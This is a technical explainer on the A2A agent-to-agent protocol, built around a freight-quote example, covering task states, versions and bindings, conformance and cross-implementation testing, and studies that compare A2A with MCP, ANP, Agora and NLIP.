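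| `INPUT_REQUIRED` | Paused | It needs the weight of the crates |
| `AUTH_REQUIRED` | Paused | It needs a login or somebody's approval |
| `COMPLETED` | Ended | The quote is ready |
| `FAILED` | Ended | The rate database is down |
| `CANCELED` | Ended | The manufacturer no longer needs the quote |
| `REJECTED` | Ended | The firm does not carry this kind of cargo |

In messages, each state's name begins with `TASK_STATE_`. A ninth value, `TASK_STATE_UNSPECIFIED`, stands for an unknown state. Some A2A tasks don't follow the diagram exactly. For example, the remote agent can reject a request at once, and the client agent can ask it to cancel work during a pause. The remote agent will try to cancel, but the work may already have finished.

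The purchasing agent might try the same firm again ten minutes after a `FAILED` status, but after `REJECTED` it should probably ask another firm. `COMPLETED` is only the remote agent's report of success, and A2A does not check whether the price is right.

The remote agent sets a task to `AUTH_REQUIRED` when it needs permission partway through the work. Suppose the shipping agent needs approval from a manager at the manufacturer before it can reserve space on a ship. It pauses the A2A task and explains what it needs. The purchasing agent can then contact the manager, refuse, or propose something else.

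The purchasing agent may be working on an A2A task for a production-planning agent. If so, it can pause that task and pass the request for approval up the delegation chain, the series of agents in which each passes work to the next. Login details should normally go straight to the agent that needs them, outside A2A, because otherwise every agent along the chain could read them. Ghumare adds that the pause does not authorise anything, and that a credential the agent obtains during one pause may not cover later requests.

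### Follow-up requests

An A2A task that has ended cannot restart, and sending it another message produces an error. If the manufacturer then decides to ship ten crates instead of eight, the purchasing agent has to send a new message, and the shipping agent creates a new A2A task for it.

The context identifier, `contextId`, links the two. The shipping agent created it with its first reply, and the purchasing agent includes it in the new message. The purchasing agent can also list the earlier A2A task under `referenceTaskIds`. The shipping agent can then look up the earlier conversation and calculate the new weight, 15,000 kg, without asking again what a crate weighs.

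*Life of a Task*, a page of the project's documentation, explains that this rule lets developers trace each artifact to one request. The price for eight crates stays on record when the price for ten arrives. A remote agent should give a revised artifact the same name as the old one, but A2A does not record that the new one replaces the old, so the client agent has to track which version is current.

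One context can contain several A2A tasks at the same time. Once it has a quote, the purchasing agent could ask for insurance and customs clearance in parallel, and each task would have its own status.

The remote agent may use a context's identifier to store the conversation, but it may delete that record after a while, so a context doesn't guarantee that the agent will remember what was said. A purchasing agent that comes back a month later should be ready to give the weight again.

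### Waiting, polling, streaming and push notifications

By default, the client agent's request stays open until the A2A task ends or pauses. This works for a five-second rate lookup, but if the shipping firm's pricing desk needs three hours, some machine along the route will probably close the connection first. Ghumare says this default is the most likely reason calls between agents time out.

The client agent can set `returnImmediately` to `true` to get the A2A task back at once, while the work continues. The specification's description of the send operation requires an immediate reply, but its definition of `returnImmediately` makes waiting the default. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for the data formats, also makes waiting the default. A developer who needs an immediate reply should therefore set the option explicitly.

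There are three ways to follow the work after that:

| Method | How it works | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Polling | The client agent asks for the status from time to time | It makes many requests and learns of changes late |
| Streaming | The remote agent sends each change over an open connection | The connection may break |
| Push notifications | The remote agent sends each change to a web address that the client agent gave it | The client agent must be reachable from outside |

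If the purchasing agent polls every five minutes, it may learn of the price up to five minutes late, which hardly matters for freight. Polling also works behind a company firewall that blocks incoming connections, so it is a sensible first choice for the manufacturer.

Streaming is better when changes are frequent or a person is watching. If the connection breaks, the client agent can subscribe again, and it first receives the current state of the A2A task. Under the specification's general rule, a stream closes when the A2A task ends, but under its rules for HTTP with JSON, a stream also closes when the task pauses. The client agent should therefore check the task's state whenever a stream closes, because the shipping agent may be waiting for an answer.

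Push notifications need no open connection and only one request per change. The remote agent must attempt each delivery at least once, but it may give up after several failures, and the same notification may arrive twice. The purchasing agent should therefore ignore duplicates and poll when a notification is overdue. Streaming and push notifications are optional, and a client agent can use either one only if the Agent Card lists it.

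A client agent that crashes and loses an A2A task's ID can ask for a list of its tasks. Resending the request is riskier because, as with MCP, it could lead to a second booking. The remote agent may use `messageId` to recognise a repeated message, but it doesn't have to.

### Bindings, versions and extensions

A2A has three standard bindings, which are sets of rules for sending its operations over a network. JSON-RPC, which MCP also uses, puts the operation's name inside the JSON. gRPC, a system for calling functions on another computer, sends compact binary messages. HTTP with JSON, which the purchasing agent used above, puts the operation in the web address.

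| Operation | JSON-RPC and gRPC | HTTP with JSON |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Send a message | `SendMessage` | `POST /message:send` |
| Check an A2A task | `GetTask` | `GET /tasks/{id}` |
| Cancel an A2A task | `CancelTask` | `POST /tasks/{id}:cancel` |

An agent that offers several bindings must provide the same operations and equivalent results through each, though speed and convenience can differ. Ghumare recommends JSON-RPC for the widest choice of clients, HTTP with JSON for easy debugging, and gRPC for agents in the same cluster of machines. A single file defines the data structures for all three bindings, so their formats should stay consistent.

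A2A defines nine errors of its own, and seven of them map to the same HTTP status code, 400. A reply therefore also has to include the error's name so the client agent can tell an unsupported version from a task it can't cancel.

According to *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026), the stable version of A2A in November 2026 was 1.0.1, and version 1.1 was a release candidate. Agents use only the first two numbers when they negotiate a version, so they treat 1.0.0 and 1.0.1 as the same. The client agent states its version in the `A2A-Version` header of each request, and the remote agent has to follow that version or return an error.

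If the version header is missing, the remote agent must assume version 0.3. This keeps old clients working, since they didn't send the header, but if a developer forgets it in a 1.0 client, the agent will treat that client's requests as 0.3. The two formats are incompatible. Version 1.0 removed the `kind` label that 0.3 put on each part of a message, and it renamed the state `working` to `TASK_STATE_WORKING`. A remote agent can support both versions by listing an interface for each in its card.

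Extensions add features that the core of A2A lacks. Suppose several shipping firms agree on an extension that fixes the labels, units and currency of a freight quote. Each firm lists the extension's identifier in its Agent Card, and a client agent requests the extension by putting that identifier in the `A2A-Extensions` header. If a firm marks the extension as required, its agent returns an error to any client agent that does not declare support. Requiring the extension makes quotes easier to interpret but shuts out client agents that could otherwise have asked in plain language.

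If a client agent requests an extension version that the remote agent doesn't support, the remote agent should ignore the extension and continue, unless the extension is required. It must not silently switch to an older version, because the two agents might then interpret the same field differently.

Developers have used A2A's extension model to create separate protocols, including the Agent Payment Protocol (AP2) and the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), according to Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026). Jones and Blount (2026), in *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem*, give the example of a restaurant that urgently needs ingredients. Its agent gets prices from suppliers' agents through A2A, reads the restaurant's inventory through MCP, and uses UCP for the checkout.

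### Opaque execution

Under A2A's principle of opaque execution, a remote agent need not reveal its reasoning, memory or tools. The purchasing agent sees the shipping agent's card, its messages, the state of the A2A task and the quote, but not the rate database, the MCP calls or the instructions the firm gave its model.

This suits companies that do business with one another but keep some information private. The shipping firm may not want customers to know its profit margin or the discount it gives a larger manufacturer. Each side can also change its own system freely. The firm could switch models, replace its MCP server or have a person prepare the quotes, and the purchasing agent would need no changes as long as the card and the messages stayed valid. Standardising a few messages is also much easier than standardising the internal plans of agents built with different frameworks.

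The principle permits secrecy but does not enforce it. A badly designed shipping agent could still write its profit margin into a message, since A2A does not inspect the text. Opacity also limits what the caller can verify. If the quote looks too high, the purchasing agent can ask for an explanation, but it cannot check whether the explanation is true.

Opacity also makes faults harder to find. One request may pass through two agents and several MCP servers, each with its own logs, and Ghumare reports that developers complain about this. He recommends logging the A2A task and context identifiers from the start, so that when a quote goes wrong, the manufacturer and the shipping firm can at least look up the same piece of work.

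### Delegation compared with a tool call

The shipping firm could have let the purchasing agent call `get_freight_rate` directly through MCP. The purchasing agent would then have had to convert crates to tonnes and determine whether the firm accepts castings. With A2A, the shipping agent does that work.

| Question | Tool call through MCP | Delegation through A2A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who plans the steps? | The calling agent | The remote agent |
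| What does the caller provide? | Inputs that fit a schema | A request in text, files or data |
| Who holds the state? | Mostly the caller, though a server can store data under a handle | The remote agent, under A2A task and context identifiers |
| Who can ask questions back? | The server, usually to get information from a user | The remote agent, which asks the client agent |

In an account published by the Agentic AI Foundation, a development team divides the two protocols by "who owns the meaning of the answer". An MCP server returns rows from a database, and the caller decides what they mean. A remote agent is also responsible for interpreting the data. In the freight example, it decides which rate applies and what the price includes.

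MCP's newer features make the boundary less clear. An MCP server can now request missing information and run a job for hours, and its developer can put an agent behind a single tool. Client software also blurs the boundary. The same team's software turns each remote agent's card into a tool that its own model can call. Microsoft's *A2A v1 Is Here* (2026) describes how the company's Agent Framework wraps a remote agent so that developers can call it like a local one. "Ask the shipping agent" may therefore be one more entry in the tool list of the purchasing agent's model.

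The choice between MCP and A2A depends mainly on which side should reason about the request. If the shipping firm only wants to publish a table of rates, an MCP tool is simpler, and its schema would have exposed the missing weight before the call. A2A is more useful when the firm wants to interpret the request, ask about it or decline it. But the manufacturer then gives up control over the steps, and a second model can make mistakes.

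### What A2A leaves open

The purchasing agent can fetch the card of a firm whose domain it knows, but if it needs quotes from every freight firm on the route, A2A has no standard registry for it to search. The project's discovery guide, reproduced in Agentic Portal's *Agent Discovery in A2A*, suggests registries that agents can search by skill, but notes that A2A doesn't prescribe an interface for them. A client agent may therefore need a separate connector for each registry.

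Anyone can build such a catalogue. API Evangelist (2026), a consultancy that helps companies manage their APIs, built one that callers can search by skill, tag and provider. It looked for cards on the hosts listed in APIs.io, a directory of APIs.

Even with a good registry, a skill description can be ambiguous. Two firms might both offer a "freight quote", one with the fuel surcharge and one without. Older agent languages tried to prevent such ambiguity with formal vocabularies, but an A2A skill is described in ordinary text with a few tags. Ghumare points out that developers still need a model or their own routing rules to match a request to an agent. He also compares the example requests in an agent's card to product copy, since other agents read them when deciding where to send work. A firm therefore has a reason to describe its agent generously.

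A2A also has no standard field for how long the quoted price of $4,180 in the artifact is valid or whether the shipping firm must honour it. The two companies have to settle those terms in a contract or an extension before the purchasing agent can safely treat the price as an offer.

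## How is it tested that two implementations of a protocol work together?

A conformance test checks one implementation against the specification. A cross-implementation test connects two implementations and checks that they can complete an exchange. Developers need both, because two programs can each follow the specification and still fail to work together.

Two implementations can conform to the same specification and still fail to work together, sometimes because the specification leaves choices open. A2A doesn't require an agent to offer all three bindings, so a purchasing agent that supports only JSON-RPC can't reach a shipping agent that offers only gRPC. Specifications can also be ambiguous, so two developers may read the same rule differently. A2A's specification, for example, is ambiguous about whether a stream closes when a task pauses.

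Testing every pair of implementations takes many more runs than testing each one for conformance. A2A has SDKs in six languages, so conformance testing takes six runs. Testing each SDK as a client against each of the others as a server takes 6 × 5 = 30 runs, or 90 with all three bindings. Including older versions would add more.

### How the MCP suite tests an implementation

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) maintainers publish the *MCP Conformance Test Framework*, which tests both servers and clients. To test a server, the suite connects to the server's address as a client. To test a client, the suite starts its own server, launches the client and checks the messages it receives from the client.

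Some scenarios send the client something it should refuse. When a user logs in, the login server's reply can include its own address, which the client must compare with the address it recorded earlier. In a check that the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers merged on 22 May 2026, the suite returns an address that matches only if the client standardizes it first, for example by changing capital letters to lower case. The client must compare the two addresses exactly and reject the reply. A client that standardizes addresses first would still work with ordinary login servers, so without this test its developer might never notice the fault.

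The results help to decide an SDK's tier, which is a public rating of how well its maintainers support it. Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers* sets these requirements, among others:

| Requirement | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conformance tests passed | 100% | 80% | No minimum |
| New protocol features | Before the new version's release | Within 6 months | No commitment |
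| Critical bugs fixed | Within 7 days | Within 2 weeks | No requirement |

The percentages cover only the required tests that apply to the SDK, and exclude experimental features, pending tests and tests whose correctness is disputed. No tier requires extensions, so a Tier 1 SDK may lack the Tasks extension that the shipping firm needs for its pricing desk. A Tier 1 SDK can drop to Tier 2 if any existing test fails on its latest stable release for four weeks in a row.

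According to the Model Context Protocol announcement, all four Tier 1 SDKs supported the current version on its release day, 28 July 2026, and the Rust SDK supported it in beta. The Ruby SDK has since reached Tier 1, with a 100% pass rate on both specification versions that Model Context Protocol (2026) scores.

Developers outside the official SDKs use the suite too. The web framework Plain runs it against its own MCP server with a list of checks that the server does not yet pass. Such a list helps developers spot new failures, but a run can then succeed even if the server does not fully conform.

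### Tests as a condition for changing MCP

Carleton (2026), a core maintainer of MCP at Anthropic, explained in April 2026 that the suite exists because small differences in behaviour build up between the SDKs as the specification changes. A rule proposed in March 2026, and since adopted, deals with this by requiring a scenario in the suite for any proposal that alters the protocol's observable behaviour. The proposal can't become final until a reference implementation passes that scenario.

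The Model Context Protocol rule also requires the proposal to have a traceability file, which links each requirement to the check that tests it or explains why there isn't one. The public file for the login change lists two requirements without a check. Both concern what login servers should do, and the suite could not yet run that kind of login against a server.

According to Carleton, version 2026-07-28 was the first release under this rule. The rule probably also improves the specification's wording, since an ambiguous sentence is hard to turn into a check. In September, Carleton also introduced hosted tests for clients and servers already in use.

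### What the MCP suite missed

*MCPGuard* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the official Python and TypeScript SDKs against the 2025-11-25 version of MCP. Both passed all 42 applicable checks in the official suite. The researchers then compared the specification's schema directly with the SDKs' code, and used a language model to search the code for missing rules that the schema can't express. They checked each suspected gap and confirmed 13 in the Python SDK and 19 in the TypeScript SDK, which the SDKs' developers reproduced.

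Most of the gaps are values that an SDK should reject but accepts. For example, the deprecated Sampling feature has a field for how much cost should matter when choosing a model. The value must be between 0 and 1, but the Python SDK accepted 1001. The official suite misses such gaps because it mostly sends valid messages. A test client can also hide them if its own SDK refuses to send the invalid value.

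The differences between the SDKs matter more for interoperability than the totals do. Of the gaps that involve the schema, 5 occur in both SDKs, 6 only in Python and 11 only in TypeScript. The TypeScript SDK enforces numeric ranges that the Python SDK ignores. A server tested only with Python clients could therefore send an out-of-range value such as 1001, and the error would go unnoticed until a TypeScript client rejected it.

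Another example in the paper concerns elicitation, a server's request for information from the user. Servers must not send links to clients that can show forms but can't open links. The SDK code checked whether the client supports elicitation, but not which kind. If the shipping firm's booking server sent a link to a client that only shows forms, the employee might never see the request for approval.

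It is unclear how often these gaps break real connections, because they can do so only when somebody sends an invalid message. Sun and colleagues sent malformed values to 32 public servers written in TypeScript. All 32 accepted a malformed web address in the descriptive data that a client sends when it connects, where it may do little harm. Of the 21 servers that supported requests to read a resource, 15 rejected a malformed resource address, 5 looked for the resource and reported that it did not exist, and 1 accepted the address.

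### A2A's two test kits

The A2A project has a separate tool for each kind of test. Its conformance test, the Technology Compatibility Kit (TCK), acts as a client agent and sends requests to a running remote agent. According to SkillsMP's *run-tck*, each requirement has an identifier, such as `CORE-SEND-001`, that developers can use to find the matching part of the specification.

A2A Project's *A2A Protocol Technology Compatibility Kit (TCK)* separates mandatory from optional requirements and uses the Agent Card to select tests. An agent whose card doesn't list streaming can therefore do well on the tests without supporting it. The kit rates agents on four levels, which *a2a-compliance* (UltraSkye, 2026) lists as non-compliant, mandatory, recommended and full-featured. Two agents with the same rating may still support different optional features.

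The Integration Test Kit (ITK) connects agents built with different SDKs. Direction matters here, because a Python client agent may work with a Go remote agent while the reverse fails. Three agents make six directed pairs. The kit covers them all with one nested instruction, which travels along a route that uses each connection exactly once:

```
Python 1.0 -> Go 1.0 -> Python 1.0 -> Go 0.3
           -> Go 1.0 -> Go 0.3 -> Python 1.0
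```

At each step, the agent reads the next agent's card, works out how to connect and forwards the rest of the instruction. The replies then travel back to the test program, which checks that the route is complete. The kit repeats this for each binding. One broken connection can stop the whole chain, so developers can also have the kit test individual pairs separately.

The resubscription scenario tests what happens after a lost connection. The client agent starts an A2A task with streaming, saves the task's identifier and disconnects. It then uses the identifier to subscribe again and resume the stream, and cancels the task. The purchasing agent would need the same steps if its connection broke while the pricing desk was preparing a quote and the manufacturer then no longer wanted the quote. The TCK can test only the remote agent's half of this, because the TCK supplies the client itself.

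A2A Project's *ITK* (2026) listed this support in mid-May 2026:

| SDK | Released 0.3 version | Released 1.0 version | Version in development |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Python | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Go | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| TypeScript | No | No | Yes |
| .NET and Java | No | No | Placeholder only |
| Rust | No | No | No |

The kit could therefore test a new TypeScript version against released Python and Go agents, but not a new Python version against a released TypeScript agent. The long list of planned work included error handling, validation of Agent Cards and the operations that check or list A2A tasks. The Python and Go projects run the kit every night and on proposed changes, and a public dashboard shows the nightly results.

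### When version 0.3 meets version 1.0

Suppose the manufacturer's purchasing agent still uses A2A 0.3 when the shipping firm upgrades to 1.0. Such gaps are common, since SDKs take time to catch up with the specification. The JavaScript SDK reached 1.0 on 22 July 2026, four months after the specification did, as Ghumare notes. The two agents now expect different names and structures:

| Item | Version 0.3 | Version 1.0 |
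| --- | --- | --- |
| Method that sends a message | `message/send` | `SendMessage` |
| Role of the client agent | `user` | `ROLE_USER` |
| Text in a message | `{"kind": "text", "text": "..."}` | `{"text": "..."}` |
| State of unfinished work | `working` | `TASK_STATE_WORKING` |
| Agent's address on its card | `url` | Inside `supportedInterfaces` |

The exchange fails before the purchasing agent has sent a message. It fetches the shipping agent's card, looks for `url` at the top level and doesn't find it. *The A2A 1.0 Milestone* shows the resulting error from the Python SDK, "Field required", and gives results for all six combinations of client and server:

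| Client | Server | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | Works |
| 0.3 | 1.0, compatibility off | Fails |
| 0.3 | 1.0, compatibility on | Works |
| 1.0 | 0.3 | Works |
| 1.0 | 1.0, compatibility off | Works |
| 1.0 | 1.0, compatibility on | Works |

A firm that upgrades its server with the default settings gets the combination that fails. To prevent the failure, the shipping firm has to list an interface for 0.3 as well as one for 1.0 on its card, and turn on the server's compatibility mode, which translates old messages into the new format. If the firm changed only the card, the purchasing agent would get past the first error and then send a message that the server can't process. Some platforms store a copy of the card, which the firm also has to update.

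A correct translation has to change some values as well as field names. In 0.3, a client agent set `blocking` to `true` to wait for the result. The 1.0 option, `returnImmediately`, has the opposite meaning, so the compatibility mode has to reverse the value. Quarkus' *A2A Java SDK 1.0.0.CR1 Released* mentions this reversal among the breaking changes. The Java SDK also records which version a client agent used when it signed up for push notifications, and sends later notifications in that format. Its developers checked their compatibility mode by running the TCK's tests for 0.3 over all three bindings, as well as tests that mix versions.

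### Agents already on the web

SDK tests don't cover mistakes a company makes when it deploys an agent. *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A* (Lane, July 2026) reported that 65 of the 20,185 hosts that responded served an Agent Card, and that only 10 of those cards passed all of Lane's checks.

That figure is not a reliable measure of conformance to version 1.0. Lane names 1.0 as the standard, but the checks fault cards for using `supportedInterfaces` or lacking a top-level `url`, and a correct 1.0 card does both. Other faults don't depend on the version. Twelve cards had something other than a list under `skills`, and one had no name. Fifteen of the 65 cards were at an address that A2A abandoned with version 0.3, where a current client agent won't look.

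A card that passes may not point to an A2A agent. Pydantic's card, one of the 10, points to an MCP server. Lane thinks companies use the card because it is the best-known machine-readable way to describe an agent, whether or not they intend to use A2A.

Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, probed 36.1 million registered domains and found 310 cards with all eight fields that version 1.0 requires, or about one per 116,000 domains. They discarded invalid cards without reporting how many, so the conformance rate can't be calculated from their study. Both surveys collected cards without asking the agents to do any work, so neither measured how many agents would answer a request correctly.

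### A correct exchange with a wrong answer

The agent in the six version tests replies "Hello from A2A Agent" to every message. The test passed when the client asked what role agent protocols will play in the economy and received this greeting. The ITK's agents also follow fixed instructions. Fixed behavior is sensible for testing a protocol because a model's varying answers would make it harder to find the cause of a failure.

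But a shipping agent could pass both A2A kits and still misinterpret the unit "ton" or quote the rate for Hamburg instead of Rotterdam. To catch either mistake, a tester has to give the agents a real request and compare the quote with the correct rate.

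## Does it matter which agent-to-agent protocol a system uses?

The choice of protocol usually has little effect on speed, because a model takes seconds to answer and a protocol typically adds milliseconds. It matters more for how two agents establish their identities and for which other agents a company can reach. Two studies from 2026 compared A2A with its alternatives and both found differences, but much of what they measured seems to come from the particular software they ran.

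### Four alternatives to A2A

ACP, the IBM protocol that has since merged into A2A, used plain web requests. The purchasing agent would send its request to the shipping agent's web address, get an address for the job in return, and fetch the quote from there. Some newer articles, including PPC Land's *France flags lock-in risk*, use "ACP" for the Agentic Commerce Protocol, an unrelated shopping standard from OpenAI and Stripe.

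Under the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), each agent first proves its identity using a decentralised identifier, which comes with a cryptographic key and needs no central company to issue it. The shipping agent signs with its private key, and the purchasing agent checks the signature with the matching public key. The two then encrypt their messages end to end, so no machine in between can read them.

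In Agora, agents agree on a routine and then reuse it. The first time they deal with each other, the purchasing and shipping agents might agree in ordinary language that a freight request gives the weight in kilograms and that the reply gives a price in dollars. They write this down, and each later message includes a hash, a short identifier computed from the document, so both agents know which routine applies. This saves effort if they exchange a thousand quotes, but not if they exchange only one.

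The Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP), a standard from Ecma International, defines a common message envelope for natural language. Each message has a field for its format, such as plain text, JSON or audio, and the receiving program handles the content accordingly. Agents describe what they can do in the conversation itself, so NLIP has no equivalent of the Agent Card to fetch first.

### Four protocols on the same jobs

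Du, Su and colleagues (2026), in *ProtocolBench*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, ran A2A, ACP, ANP and Agora through four scenarios. They kept the model (Qwen2.5-VL-72B), its settings, the prompts, the computer and the agents' workflow the same, and swapped only the software that carries the messages. The scenarios were:

- Document questions: a planner sets up a team of two, four or eight agents to answer questions from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. Another model grades the work from 1 to 5.
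- Queue: a coordinator hands out 1,000 questions to four workers.
- Failures: eight agents in a ring each hold a fragment of the documents and pass questions along. Every two minutes the test kills three of them, and they try to rejoin two seconds later.
- Security: two agents acting as doctors discuss ten medical cases while the researchers try to intercept, replay or forge messages.

| Result | A2A | ACP | ANP | Agora |
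| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Document questions: average number of successes | 9.29 | 5.25 | 7.28 | 6.27 |
| Document questions: average grade | 2.51 | 2.27 | 2.14 | 2.33 |
| Queue: total time (minutes) | 40.45 | 40.28 | 47.38 | 54.97 |
| Queue: average time per question (seconds) | 9.70 | 9.66 | 11.36 | 13.14 |
| Failures: answer discovery kept afterwards | 98.85% | 92.41% | 86.96% | 81.29% |
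| Failures: recovery time (seconds) | 8.00 | 8.05 | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| Security: checks passed, out of five | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

The two queue results are equivalent, because the total time follows from the time per question. Four workers sharing 1,000 questions handle about 250 each, which at 9.66 seconds per question takes just over 40 minutes. The difference between ACP and A2A is not statistically significant, but Agora took 36.5% longer than ACP.

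Agora's message format seems unlikely to add 3.5 seconds per question. Du and colleagues separately timed the encoding and decoding of messages, which with four workers took 0.13 milliseconds under ACP and 4.00 under Agora, a difference of about a thousandth of the gap. They attribute the slower results to encryption and session handling in ANP and to the selection of routines in Agora, but these steps shouldn't normally take seconds on a single computer either. Individual answers took between 6.88 and 14.24 seconds under ACP, but between 0.24 and 50.10 seconds under ANP. Since the model and questions were the same, the wider spread under ANP probably reflects how the worker programs queued or handled their calls to the model.

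The researchers repeated the queue test with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash and found the same ranking. However, they report times of about 0.1 to 4 milliseconds for this check, far too short for a large model to answer anything. These times closely match the encoding times, so the check doesn't help explain the missing seconds.

The table's percentages for the failure scenario are relative to a low starting rate. Under A2A, agents found answers to 14.74% of questions before the failures and 14.57% afterwards. Under Agora, the rate fell from 14.91% to 12.12%. The prompt encouraged agents to count even partial information as an answer, and Du and colleagues treat the rate as a sign that messages still get through, not as a measure of accuracy.

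The paper's explanation is that an A2A agent in its setup stored almost nothing about its connections, so it could answer as soon as it restarted, while ANP and Agora agents first had to rebuild their sessions. That is plausible, and it would be an effect of protocol design. But the paper contradicts itself about the setup. According to the main text, each protocol used its own methods for retrying and reconnecting, but according to the appendix, those methods were switched off and one shared layer handled recovery for all four protocols. If the appendix is right, the test shows much less about how each protocol recovers.

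The document questions produced the largest relative gap, which is also the hardest to explain. Du and colleagues suggest that A2A's light messages and Agent Cards suit a planner that coordinates agents in turns, but lighter messages don't help a model read a document. Missed deadlines from slow delivery don't seem to explain the gap either, because ACP had the fewest successes here despite being the fastest protocol on the queue. The paper gives only averages for this scenario, so some of the gap may also be chance.

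A2A and ACP failed the same two security checks. The first tested whether TLS, the encryption behind HTTPS, could be weakened or an agent could be made to accept a bad certificate. The second tested whether captured network traffic contained readable content. ANP passed both because identity and encryption are part of its design. Agora passed after the researchers configured it with strict TLS and restricted access to the addresses that reveal information about the system. A2A supports mutual TLS, in which both sides present certificates, so an A2A agent hardened with the same care might well have passed more checks.

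### Mixing protocols

No protocol performed best on every measure, so Du and colleagues built ProtocolRouter, a program that picks a protocol for each part of a system. It first discards any protocol that fails a hard requirement, such as end-to-end encryption, then chooses among the rest based on stated preferences and, optionally, past performance.

The test of the router used 60 written descriptions of systems, with 180 parts in total and one correct protocol for each part. The router chose correctly for 71.2% of the parts from the specifications alone, and for 81.7% when it also had performance data. For systems with five parts, it got every part right in only 10% of cases, or 25% with the performance data.

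The router also ran the original scenarios. It recovered from failures in 6.55 seconds, compared with 8.00 for A2A alone, and averaged 9.90 successes on the document questions, compared with A2A's 9.29. But the router had chosen A2A in the failure scenario, so its faster recovery is not evidence for mixing protocols. The two A2A set-ups differed by 1.45 seconds, while the recovery times of the four protocols on their own were all within 0.05 seconds of one another.

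The results on document questions have a similar problem. In 144 of 165 recorded assignments, the router used only ACP and Agora, the two protocols with the fewest successes when used alone. The scores may depend heavily on the surrounding code or on luck, which is a simpler explanation than the two protocols complementing each other unusually well.

When two agents use different protocols, a bridge has to translate each message by moving its contents from one format's fields into the other's. Translation took an average of 0.8 milliseconds per message in a local test, so 1,000 messages would add less than a second.

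The bigger problem is security. Suppose the purchasing agent uses ANP and the shipping agent uses A2A. The purchasing agent encrypts its request for the bridge, which must decrypt it to rewrite it. The bridge then sends the new version over an ordinary HTTPS connection. Whoever runs the bridge can read the request or change the weight from 12 tonnes to 15. The purchasing agent's signature doesn't help, because it matches the original message, not the rewritten one.

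The bridge could attach the signed original, but the shipping agent would need software that supports ANP to check it, and an agent with that software would have little need for a bridge. A company that chooses ANP for its encryption therefore keeps that protection only until its messages reach the first bridge.

### The cost of one hop

A hop is one transfer of work from an agent to the next. *The Cost of a Hop* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026) times hops under NLIP and A2A in a three-agent system. The first agent receives a transcribed question, the second uses a model to pick relevant Reddit communities, and the third searches them. The hop to the search agent requires little computation because no model runs during it.

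On a computer with an Apple M2 Pro chip, the light hop took 66.14 milliseconds with A2A's official Python SDK and 7.92 with NLIP. A full run, which included the model's work, averaged 858.76 milliseconds with the SDK and 777.50 with NLIP. Python-A2A, a separate implementation of A2A, took 32.17 milliseconds for the light hop and 780.72 for the full run, almost the same as NLIP's full-run time.

Over 20 light hops, the difference between the official SDK and NLIP would be:

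(66.14 − 7.92) × 20 = 58.22 × 20 ≈ 1,164 milliseconds

That is a little under 1.2 seconds, which somebody waiting at a screen would notice. But if each of 20 agents in a chain ran a model for three-quarters of a second, the models alone would take about 15 seconds, so the protocol would matter much less. The calculation assumes that every hop in a long chain adds the same delay. Sinha and colleagues measured only two hops per run and describe their results for longer chains as a projection.

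Nearly all of the difference comes from setting up the connection. On an M1 computer, setup took 62.71 of 69.10 milliseconds with the official SDK and 2.56 of 7.24 milliseconds with NLIP. Writing the message took about a tenth of a millisecond or less with either, so A2A's structured format adds almost no time. The researchers think the SDK fetches the Agent Card and creates a new client for each request, though they didn't trace this in the code.

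A2A doesn't require any of that repetition. A purchasing agent that requests quotes from the same firm all day can keep the card and the connection. When Sinha and colleagues turned on connection caching, which does roughly this, the gap shrank a great deal:

| Computer and A2A software | A2A hop (ms) | NLIP hop (ms) | Extra time over 20 hops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M2 Pro, official SDK | 66.14 | 7.92 | 1.16 s |
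| M2 Pro, Python-A2A | 32.17 | 7.92 | 0.49 s |
| M3 Pro, official SDK | 31.51 | 7.55 | 0.48 s |
| M1, official SDK with caching | 19.93 | 7.24 | 0.25 s |
| M3 Pro, official SDK with caching | 9.60 | 7.55 | 0.04 s |

In a larger test with 200 questions on the M3 Pro, A2A with caching was slightly faster than NLIP on one of the two hops. On the M1, caching removed the connection overhead but made sending the message more than three times slower, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

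All of these runs sent one request at a time. A real shipping agent may handle hundreds of requests at once, and the gap could then grow or disappear. The researchers also have ties to NLIP. All four work for IBM or its subsidiary Red Hat, and the names R. Sinha and A. Das appear on a forthcoming paper presenting the NLIP standard. But IBM also has a seat on A2A's steering committee, so it has a stake in both protocols, and the caching test weakened the case for NLIP.

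### How much of this is the protocol?

*The Cost of a Hop* gives the clearer answer because it includes two implementations of A2A. Although both follow the same protocol, one was about twice as fast as the other on the light hop. Most of NLIP's lead disappeared with caching and a faster computer. The remaining gap could come from A2A's extra steps or from a slower library.

Du and colleagues tested one implementation of each protocol. They planned to compare optimised and minimal implementations and expected the rankings to hold, but they report no results from that comparison. Their finding that Agora is slower than ACP therefore applies only to version 0.2.0 of one Agora package and version 1.0.3 of one ACP package in this set-up.

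Both studies also used A2A libraries from before version 1.0 (0.3.3 in ProtocolBench and 0.3.23 in *The Cost of a Hop*), so neither shows whether an agent that runs version 1.0 is faster or slower.

Some differences do come from the protocols themselves. ANP's specification covers identity and encryption between agents with no prior contact, and tuning can't add these to a protocol that lacks them. If a protocol needs a session, a system using it will always have to rebuild something after a crash. These properties are a better reason to choose a protocol than either set of timings. The manufacturer in the freight example probably already has a contract with its shipping firm and can exchange keys when it opens the account, so A2A's ordinary web logins may be enough.

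### Could MCP do the whole job?

A developer can also make a remote agent available as an MCP tool. The shipping firm could put its agent behind a tool called `request_freight_quote`, which takes a description of the cargo and returns a price. The manufacturer's agent probably contains an MCP client already, so its developer would have one fewer protocol to learn, secure and upgrade. The argument for this approach has become stronger since July 2026, when MCP improved its support for follow-up questions and long jobs.

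IAB Tech Lab, which sets technical standards for online advertising, publishes reference agents for buying and selling ads. Rijo notes that these agents use MCP as the main route and A2A for conversational queries. Buyers and sellers of advertising are separate companies, which is the situation A2A was designed for.

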